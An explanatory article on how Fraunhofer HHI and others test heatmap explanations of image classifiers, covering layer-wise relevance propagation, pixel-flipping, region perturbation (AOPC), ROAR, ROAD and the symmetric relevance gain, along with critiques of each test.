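# How Fraunhofer HHI evaluates explanations of neural networks: pixel-flipping, region perturbation and Quantus

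## What does a heatmap claim, and why is it hard to check?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of why a trained model gave a particular output. For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a heatmap, a picture the same size as the input in which every pixel has a score for its importance to the decision. The many methods for computing these scores, called attribution methods, often disagree about the same image and model, so anyone relying on a heatmap needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one. The Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute in Berlin, has worked on this problem since 2015 with the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and other partners.

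### From an image to a score

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a number f(x) for a class such as "boat". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes that number as the amount of evidence for or against the class. A classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand such numbers and outputs the class with the highest number.

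If f were a weighted sum of the pixel values, its weights would show which pixels count. In a deep neural network, many layers of small computing units, or neurons, lie between the pixels and the score. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons below it by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The effect of one pixel therefore depends on the others and differs from image to image. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) notes that the best indicator of a ship may be the wheelhouse in one picture and the sails or the bow in another.

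A heatmap explains one classifier's output for one class on one image. It does not show what the class looks like in general. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that wheels and handlebars may be typical of bicycles, but they do not explain the classification of a photograph in which they are hidden. If the classifier still outputs "bicycle", the reason must lie elsewhere in the picture, perhaps in the cyclist.

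### Three attribution methods

The same paper, whose journal version appeared in 2017, compares three ways of computing the pixel scores.

Sensitivity analysis uses the partial derivatives of the score. A pixel's derivative is the rate at which f(x) would rise or fall if the pixel's value changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to a large image classifier with 1,000 classes. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and so three derivatives, which the method merges into one size:

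$$h_p = \left\lVert \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \right\rVert$$

Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three in absolute value, and the 2017 comparison also used the square root of the sum of their squares. Both methods discard the sign, so a high score means that the output is highly sensitive to a pixel, but not whether the pixel counts for or against the class.

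Deconvolution runs a signal backwards through the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed it to show which pattern in an image had activated a given neuron deep inside a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. At each layer, the procedure returns the signal to the position where the network had found the largest value in a small neighbourhood (the "pooling" step), sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Samek and colleagues started it from the class score and used the result as a heatmap. They object that setting negative values to zero discards the evidence against the class, and that no rule connects the size of the pixel scores with f(x). They add that the filters are the same for every image, so in a network without pooling layers the heatmap is no longer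 specific to the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from its treatment of negative values, deconvolution amounts to computing the derivative, as sensitivity analysis does.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. The procedure begins with f(x) at the output, shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then shares out each neuron's portion in the same way until it reaches the pixels. A conservation rule holds the total constant at every layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the classifier's output:

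$$\sum_p h_p = f(x)$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electric current that enters a circuit at one point and leaves it at several, with nothing lost on the way. Conservation alone does not fix how a neuron divides its portion. One of the formulas in the 2017 comparison is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{k} z_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

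Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and z_ij is what neuron i in the lower layer contributed to neuron j, calculated as the output of i times the weight of the connection. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 10 and three neurons contributed 3, 2 and −1 to it, 4 in total. With ε set to zero, they receive relevances of 7.5, 5 and −2.5, which add up to 10. The negative portion marks evidence against the class. The term ε keeps the denominator away from zero when contributions cancel out, but some relevance is lost as a result. Samek and colleagues ran the formula with ε at 0.01 and at 100, as well as a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately and conserves the total exactly.

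### What would change the score, and what produced it

Take a classifier with two inputs, f = 3x₁ + x₂, and an input where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 5, which gives a score of 5. Sensitivity analysis ranks x₁ first, because a small change in x₁ moves the score three times as much as the same change in x₂. LRP assigns 0 to x₁ and all 5 to x₂, because x₁ contributed nothing to the score. Both results are correct answers to different questions. Montavon and colleagues write that sensitivity analysis of a car detector answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a decomposition such as LRP addresses the more basic question of what makes it a car.

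Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Sensitivity analysis would mark the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably raise the score. The heatmap in their paper instead attributes the score to the red comb and wattle.

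Bach and colleagues want to explain the difference between the classifier's actual score, f(x), and a score of zero, where the classifier is maximally uncertain. The derivative gives the slope of the score at the image, but that slope need not point towards the nearest place where the score reaches zero. Deconvolution's pixel scores are neither derivatives nor shares of f(x).

Ranking all three methods on one scale requires first deciding what the heatmap is for. Someone who wants to know which edit would raise a score has good reason to choose sensitivity analysis. The 2017 comparison is about what made the network reach its decision, and it acknowledges that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem".

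### Who did the work

HHI did most of the research jointly with other institutions. Wojciech Samek heads the artificial intelligence department at HHI, and Sebastian Lapuschkin, who published the 2015 papers under the name Sebastian Bach, has worked there throughout. Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, at TU Berlin, and Alexander Binder, in Singapore and at TU Berlin, wrote the early papers with them. *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute to which Müller and Samek both belong, credits LRP to a team they led and calls it the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks. That description is generous, because the papers on sensitivity maps and deconvolution had come out two years earlier.

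The software library Quantus, which collects tests for explanations, has similar origins. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2023) lists authors from HHI, including Samek and Lapuschkin, alongside Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne of the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab, then at TU Berlin. The code is in a repository under that lab's name. Höhne's work has since moved to Potsdam. *Explaining4.0*, by the University of Potsdam and ATB Potsdam, is the final report on a project that funded part of Quantus and ran until the end of 2024.

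The people who test attribution methods thus also invented one of them, which is worth remembering wherever LRP comes out on top. Samek and colleagues respond that their test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, and that it doesn't use the conservation rule on which LRP rests. They also used classifiers trained by other researchers, without modifying them. Sensitivity analysis was not entirely a rival's method either, since Müller had co-authored a 2010 paper on explaining individual decisions that Simonyan and colleagues cite as an earlier use of a similar technique.

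### No correct heatmap to compare with

In principle, people can test a classifier by labelling some images and counting its errors. Heatmaps have no such labels. As Samek and colleagues observe in their 2020 review, an expert could draw the correct heatmap for a photograph only by understanding how the network decides, which is what the heatmap was meant to reveal. Hedström and colleagues add that researchers have no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) still names the absence of "ground truth", meaning a known right answer, as a main obstacle.

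Conservation, the requirement that pixel scores add up to the model's output f(x), is not enough to check a heatmap. Bach and colleagues note that many different sets of scores can meet it, and that some of them make no sense. Their counterexample works even for a weighted sum. Suppose one input contributes +5 and another −2, for a total of 3. A sensible decomposition reports +5 and −2. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the absolute sizes instead gives about 2.14 and 0.86, which also add up to 3 but present the second input's evidence against the class as evidence for it.

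Many papers print a few heatmaps and invite readers to agree with them. This is an unreliable check, because people judge a heatmap by what they themselves would look at. If the classifier relies on something else, the heatmap that viewers find most convincing is the wrong one. Hedström and colleagues call humans "questionable judges of quality", though they keep visual inspection as a complement to measurement.

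Measuring how much of a heatmap falls inside an outline of the object is a flawed test of an explanation, although it looks more objective because the outline can be drawn in advance. Samek and colleagues illustrate the problem with three heatmaps for a handwritten "3". The first is random and cannot be interpreted. The second is a segmentation, which colours in the whole digit and nothing else. It matches the outline perfectly but is a poor explanation, because the highlighted pixels alone do not distinguish a "3" from an "8" or a "9". The third, a relevance heatmap, marks the horizontal bar in the middle and also the empty space on the left, where an "8" would have a stroke. That empty space is part of the evidence, but a segmentation mask always leaves it out because it covers only the digit.

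An object mask also stays the same whichever class one asks about. When Bach and colleagues computed an LRP heatmap for the hypothesis that the digit was a "9", the gap at the upper left, where a "9" closes its loop, counted against the hypothesis, and the gap at the lower left counted in its favour. For such reasons, they refused to use object masks as the standard for their digit heatmaps. Background can matter in photographs too, and in their examples blue sky seemed to contribute to the classification of aeroplanes.

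The "3" example is a convincing argument against outlines, but it is weaker evidence for the relevance heatmap. Samek and colleagues praise that heatmap because it "reflects human intuition very well", but a few pages later they warn against using that standard. The picture does not establish that the network used the gap on the left, and testing that requires changing the network's input.

A heatmap also depends on the quality of the classifier. According to the same paper, a random classifier will yield random heatmaps, however good the attribution method. A noisy heatmap can therefore result from a poor attribution method or accurately reflect a badly trained network, and nobody can tell which from the heatmap alone.

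Some researchers build artificial images so that they have a correct heatmap to compare against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy picture-book backgrounds unrelated to the class, and takes the outline of the shape as the correct heatmap. This is reasonable as long as the model has learned the shapes, which the paper assumes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead derive the answer from the model's output. They delete one component of an artificial input and take the resulting drop in the score as that component's true importance. Both methods rely on data built to have a right answer, which ordinary photographs are not guaranteed to have.

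### Is the heatmap wrong, or the model?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish what determines an image's label from what the model uses to predict it. Whether a heatmap reflects the model is therefore a separate question from whether the model is right. An explanation that reflects the model is called faithful. If a model relies on the wrong parts of an image, a faithful heatmap should highlight those parts.

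Lapuschkin and colleagues found a clear instance in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used photo collection. They compared a neural network with an older type of model based on Fisher vectors. Both were highly accurate on the test images. On a picture of a horse, the LRP heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the heatmap for the older model was brightest on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, a flaw that had gone unnoticed until then. Someone grading the two heatmaps by eye, or against an outline of the horse, would have failed the second.

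The bright corner alone could mean either that the model relied on the tag or that the attribution method had put relevance in the wrong place. The researchers edited the pictures to find out which. When they cut the tag out, the older model's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the neural network's hardly moved. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had correctly shown that the older model relied on the tag to identify horses. Pixel-flipping and region perturbation use the same method systematically, changing the input and then checking the score.

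## How do pixel-flipping and region perturbation score a heatmap?

Both tests destroy parts of an image in the order the heatmap ranks them, and record how far the classifier's score falls. If the heatmap ranks the pixels that matter most first, the score should drop early. Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping in 2015, in the same paper as LRP. Samek and colleagues then extended it to colour photographs with region perturbation.

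### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Almost every pixel is black or white, so each has an opposite. The researchers scaled the values from −1 for white to 1 for black, and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Their network classified 99.2% of digits correctly. They computed LRP heatmaps for the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set, flipped pixels in several orders and tracked the network's average output.

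Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the output for the correct digit fall sharply, while starting with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero made it fall very slowly. The average over all ten digits showed the same difference.

Pixels with negative scores count against a class, so the researchers tested them differently. They took an image of a 3, computed the heatmap for the wrong answer "8" and flipped the most negative pixels first, which removed evidence against an 8. The output for "3" fell sharply, and once they had flipped enough pixels, the network classified the image as an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. The digit became a "noisy blob on top of a stick", and the output for "9" rose only moderately.

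In another run they flipped only pixels outside the digit's strokes, again starting with the highest scores. The output for the correct digit still fell fast, and the threes turned into eights, because blackening the empty space on the left closes the loops. The network had evidently used that empty space as evidence for a 3, which supports Bach and colleagues' decision not to judge digit heatmaps by object masks.

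The paper calls its analysis "semi-quantitative" and says that digits give it a "mild bias" in favour of LRP. Digits are easy for a network to learn, and people and networks probably look for similar things in them. A bigger limitation is that the paper tests no attribution method besides LRP. It compares the pixels LRP scores highly with those it scores near zero and with randomly chosen pixels, so the result does not show that another method would have done worse.

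### From pixels to regions

A colour pixel has no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues had already noted that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or the fur of a koala. Samek and colleagues therefore allow any way of destroying the content of an image, and they apply it to small regions as well as to single pixels. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their heatmap scores, highest first.
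2. Record the classifier's score f for the intact image.
3. Replace the content of the top-ranked region, for example with random colours, and record f again.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones destroyed, until L regions are gone.
5. Average the drops in f over all steps and all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right) \right\rangle$$

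Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same image after k regions are removed, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. The perturbation curve plots f against the number of regions removed, and a curve that falls early has a larger area above it. The test needs no labelled images because f is the score for the class the network predicted for the intact image.

In an invented example, an image has three regions and a starting score of 0.9. Removing the regions in the heatmap's order, most relevant first (MoRF), lowers the score quickly. If they are removed least relevant first (LeRF), most of the drop comes at the end.

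| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Drop from the starting score | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.7 ÷ 4 = 0.425 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.95 ÷ 4 = 0.2375 |

Both orders end at 0.2 because they remove the same three regions, so they differ only in when the drops occur. Samek and colleagues used only the MoRF order because they cared mainly about the highly relevant regions. Some later papers run both orders and score a heatmap by the gap between the two curves. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for a recent type of image network, still uses this form of pixel-flipping.

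### The 2017 comparison

Samek and colleagues tested LRP, deconvolution and sensitivity analysis on two classifiers, one that recognises objects and one that recognises scenes such as an abbey or a volcano. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012 for objects, and MIT Places and SUN397 for scenes.

Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. The researchers removed a region by filling it with uniform noise, random values in which every colour is equally likely. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They removed the first 100 regions, 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. As a baseline, they removed regions in random order.

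LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second, clearly above the random baseline. Sensitivity analysis came last, and on SUN397 it fell below the baseline, so choosing regions at random would have found the important ones sooner. On MIT Places it did better than random, at least over the first removals, although the same network classified both collections. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places, and its derivatives may identify important regions poorly on the less familiar SUN397 photographs. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

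All three methods beat the random baseline by more on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene collections. Photographs of objects tend to have less cluttered backgrounds, so removing a random square often destroys nothing important. Cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so random removal does damage too.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. LRP came first at every size, but the order of the other two methods depended on the size, with deconvolution beating sensitivity analysis only at 9 and 19 pixels. Their explanation is that deconvolution heatmaps tend to reproduce the shapes of the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide, and that a much smaller square barely disturbs such a shape.

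Both networks followed a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, so the ranking may not hold for later networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compares eight attribution methods on six network designs and four image collections, in both removal orders. The rankings often differed between settings but changed little during a single training run.

### File size and training progress

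Samek and colleagues also compare the heatmaps' compressed file sizes, a check that does not involve the classifier. A good heatmap should highlight only the relevant regions, so it should contain little noise and therefore compress well. On ILSVRC2012, the average PNG heatmap was 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for sensitivity analysis. The average JPEG sizes were 13, 18 and 22 KB. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two collections, and this order matched their ranking by AOPC.

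That agreement only weakly supports the ranking, because file size measures how tidy a heatmap is. A blank heatmap would produce the smallest file but explain nothing. Samek and colleagues treat file size as an auxiliary criterion.

Their last experiment uses AOPC to assess the network rather than the attribution method. They computed AOPC at successive points while training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that it rose with the network's accuracy. They attribute this to a well-trained network picking out the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on overall image statistics. If the link held generally, AOPC could help estimate a network's quality without labelled test images. They describe the result as first evidence and leave a thorough study to future work.

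Later research casts doubt on using AOPC to compare networks. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the highest and lowest possible values depend on the model. They compare two weighted sums of four inputs, both with an output of 1.0. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The second depends mostly on one input, with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A perfect ranking of the inputs gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first sum and 0.90 for the second (their version leaves out the initial step, where nothing has been removed and the drop is zero). In their experiments with language models, the highest achievable AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

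*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) adds that a change in a model's calibration alone (how its confidence relates to its accuracy) can shift the result. Where f is a probability, it can drop by no more than its starting value, so a network that starts at 0.95 can lose almost twice as much as one that starts at 0.5. Networks usually become more confident as they train, so AOPC on CIFAR-10 could have risen even if the heatmaps did not get better at ranking regions.

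The comparison of LRP with the two other methods is much less vulnerable to this problem, because it ranks methods on the same network and images. When Edin and colleagues rescaled AOPC to each model's possible range, the ranking of models changed considerably, but the ranking of attribution methods within each model mostly stayed the same.

### A test designed by the inventors of LRP

The group that invented LRP also designed the test, chose the competing methods and reported that LRP did best. Samek and colleagues reply that the test never uses the conservation rule, and they argue that the set-up put LRP at a slight disadvantage. LRP was meant for classifiers in which a score of zero means maximal uncertainty, and these two networks probably have no such neutral point at zero. Samek and colleagues also kept the LRP settings from the 2015 paper without tuning them for the test.

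The reply about conservation is correct, since the AOPC formula doesn't depend on whether the pixel scores add up to f(x). But a test can still suit one method better for other reasons. Sensitivity analysis identifies the pixels where a tiny change in the right direction would move the score most, whereas noise changes pixels by large amounts and in every direction. Because sensitivity analysis discards the sign, it can also rank a region with strong evidence against the class near the top, while LRP ranks such a region near the bottom. Destroying that region raises the score and lowers AOPC.

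Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to removal tests in general because, they argue, such a test is itself an attribution method. The leave-one-out method computes a word's importance by deleting it from the sentence and recording the drop in the score. A test that deletes words therefore partly measures how closely other methods resemble leave-one-out. In an experiment on classifying sentences as positive or negative, Ju and colleagues could make any of three methods score best by changing how the test altered the words. They warn that researchers can "customize evaluation metrics to their advantage".

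This objection does not explain LRP's win, because LRP passes the score back through the network once and overwrites nothing. The method most similar to region perturbation would overwrite each square separately and rank the squares by how much the score drops. Samek and colleagues did not include such a method, though it is the most obvious challenger on this test. The two methods that LRP beat also work by a backward pass.

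Results from papers that did not introduce LRP carry more weight here. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a deletion test on ResNet-18, a deeper network than those of 2017. The researchers removed pixels whose importance they could guarantee against small changes in the input. For heatmaps computed at the input layer, LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the score, caused the steepest drop after the first step. In *MambaLIFT*, the paper's own new method outscored MambaLRP, an adaptation of LRP, on both networks tested, so this conflict of interest exists outside the Berlin group too.

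### What a high AOPC leaves open

AOPC depends only on the order in which a heatmap ranks the regions. A heatmap that scores three regions 100, 2 and 1 gets the same AOPC as one that scores them 3, 2 and 1. The test therefore cannot detect the error in Bach and colleagues' counterexample, where a bad decomposition presents evidence against the class as evidence for it, because the good and bad decompositions rank the inputs in the same order. So although the test can be defended on the grounds that it ignores the conservation rule, LRP's high AOPC is not evidence that the sizes or signs of its scores are right.

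Other measures use the sizes of the scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses one called infidelity, which uses the scores to predict how much f will change and compares the prediction with the actual change. The paper shows that infidelity and comprehensiveness, a close relative of AOPC that measures the drop after deleting the top-ranked features, can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output. A high AOPC supports the claim that the order of the regions fits the network's behaviour under one kind of removal, which is narrower than some reasonable definitions of faithfulness.

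Cumulative removal causes a further difficulty. Each region is removed after those ranked above it, so the drop at each step also depends on which regions are already missing. In the invented example, removing the top-ranked region causes a drop of 0.4 if it goes first and 0.5 if it goes last, so neither figure measures that region's importance alone.

Suppose a network recognises a bicycle as long as at least one wheel is visible. Removing the first wheel doesn't change the network's score, and the whole drop occurs when the second is removed. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove that, in general, an interaction between several inputs affects the curve only once the last of them has changed. Removing one region at a time and restoring it before removing the next would not solve the problem, because each wheel would then seem irrelevant.

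So a reasonable way of dividing credit among inputs does not always score best on the test. Hama and colleagues demonstrate this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every possible order. One version of their example has three inputs that raise an output by 3, 2 and 1 when changed alone. The first two overlap, and together they add only 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the second input ranks above the third. Changing the inputs in that order raises the output by 3, then 3.5, then 4.5 in total, and these sum to a score of 11. Changing the third input before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a better score of 11.5 even though this order contradicts the Shapley values. The Shapley order and the best-scoring order always agree when the inputs do not interact, but in deep networks the inputs do interact.

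AOPC is also an average over many images, so it can hide large differences between them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used it to rank four attribution methods and a simple edge detector separately for each image in CIFAR-10. They measured how well the rankings agreed across images and concluded that such scores can be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps. The method with the best average can still produce a worse heatmap than another method for a particular photograph, so the average is of little use to someone who has to rely on a single heatmap.

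## Does the ranking change with the way pixels are removed?

The ranking of explanation methods does change with the way pixels are removed, and sometimes a different method comes first. This happens because the altered images are unlike those the classifier was trained on, which is also the main objection to pixel-flipping and region perturbation. Region perturbation, for example, adds squares of random colours, which no ordinary photograph contains. When the score falls, the square may have hidden evidence for the class, or the classifier may be reacting to the square itself.

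Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar appearance of altered images can lower a network's accuracy. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information a network needs, so lost information cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy.

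Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how this can mislead. They tested Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method that produces coarse, blob-shaped heatmaps. Masking pixels in random order lowered the network's score faster than masking them in Grad-CAM's order. By this test, a random ranking is better than Grad-CAM's, a conclusion Wang and Wang reject. Scattered holes probably disturb a network more than one compact hole of the same total area.

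The 2017 comparison is less prone to this problem, because Samek and colleagues used the same noise-filled squares for every method and for the random baseline. But a square may disturb the network more in one place than in another, so the ranking could still be unfair.

### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute heatmaps for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network on the altered images. If the new network does badly, the pixels ranked highest in the heatmaps were important. The grey patches are no longer unfamiliar input, since the new network was trained on images that contain them.

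They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy dropped only when they began removing the informative inputs.

Several common methods did badly on photographs. Sensitivity analysis did no better than a random ranking, and neither did integrated gradients, which adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

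ROAR requires a lot of computation. The study needed 540 altered datasets, and the researchers trained five networks for each method and removal level. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. If a network recognises bicycles only by their wheels, and the wheels are removed from every training image, a new network can learn to use the frame instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even though the heatmap was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and test several removal levels to address it, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant inputs are gone.

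The shape of the removed area also affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any heatmap. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. They then blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' lead may come from the compact shape of the areas they remove. Retraining therefore seems to favour compact heatmaps, while Wang and Wang's example suggests that a test without retraining can favour scattered ones.

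### Filling the holes less visibly

Another response is to make the removed pixels harder to notice. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the outline of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, a network might have to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes it. A retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap scores poorly.

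The effect is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the outlines alone, without pixel values. For one attribution method, it classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. A little random noise then makes the filling harder to detect.

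To see whether this helped, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in both removal orders and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without retraining, the correlation between the two orders was 0.01 with a fixed filling colour and 0.58 with the new filling. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the new filling, so ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

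A correlation of 0.58 still leaves considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. The preference for compact shapes also remains. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the heatmaps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Samek and colleagues in Berlin made a similar change in their 2021 journal review of explanation methods. They filled removed regions by inpainting, which estimates the missing content from the surrounding pixels, instead of using noise as they had before.

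### Forty versions of one test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, investigated how far such choices matter. Stefan Blücher worked at TU Berlin, Johanna Vielhaben at HHI and Nils Strodthoff at the University of Oldenburg. They ran the test on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 versions, combining five removal methods, four region sizes and two networks. The removal methods were:

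- the average colour of the dataset
- content from a random training image
- a colour drawn from the photograph itself
- a simple inpainting algorithm
- inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content

The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when regions were removed most relevant first, and 23 when they were removed least relevant first. Anyone who wanted a particular method to look good could search for a suitable version. The paper gives this example, with the best method first:

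| Removal method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis |

Integrated gradients comes first or last depending on the combination. Changing the removal method has the same effect here as reversing the order.

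Blücher and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to the random baseline. They remove regions in random order, average the network's score for the original class over the whole curve, and call the result R-OMS ("reference-out-of-model-scope"). A high value means that the network still recognises the original content after many random removals, which they take as a sign that the altered images are reliable inputs. Diffusion inpainting had the highest values. Filling regions with content from other training images gave low values, even though every inserted piece was a natural image, because the pieces conflicted with the rest of the photograph.

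The network also matters. Both networks were ResNet-50s, but one was trained with a more elaborate procedure that used heavily altered images. It still recognised photographs full of average-coloured patches that confused the other network, which a person could not have predicted by looking at the images. Across the experiments, though, the removal method affected R-OMS most, followed by the number of regions, the network and the shape of the regions.

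### The area between the two curves

The random baseline also limits how well a heatmap can do. If a network's score lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.8 under random removal, a heatmap can beat the baseline by at most 0.2 when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and by at most 0.8 when the most relevant are removed first. If the baseline is 0.2, the limits are reversed. In the 40 versions, the curves of different attribution methods lay further apart when the limit was higher. The correlation between their separation and R-OMS was 0.88 for most relevant first and −0.92 for least relevant first.

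The proposed solution is to add the two gains. Let A be the average score along a curve and R the average under random removal:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \underbrace{(R - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}})}_{\text{gain, most relevant first}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R)}_{\text{gain, least relevant first}} = A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain. R cancels out, leaving the area between the two curves. A random heatmap scores zero on average, and a higher value is better.

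In the invented example with three regions, removing the most relevant regions first gave scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.475. Removing the least relevant first gave 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.2, which average 0.6625. SRG is therefore 0.6625 − 0.475 = 0.1875. If random removal averaged 0.55, the two gains would be 0.075 and 0.1125. If it averaged 0.6, they would be 0.125 and 0.0625, which also add up to 0.1875.

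With SRG, the 40 versions gave only seven rankings, which differed only among neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also became steadier. The variance of LRP's score across the versions was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the most-relevant-first gain and 0.0128 for the least-relevant-first gain. Researchers can therefore use the simple inpainting algorithm and avoid the computation a diffusion model requires.

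Blücher and colleagues note that Samek and colleagues had already discussed a similar measure in the appendix of their region perturbation paper, but that later work had not adopted it.

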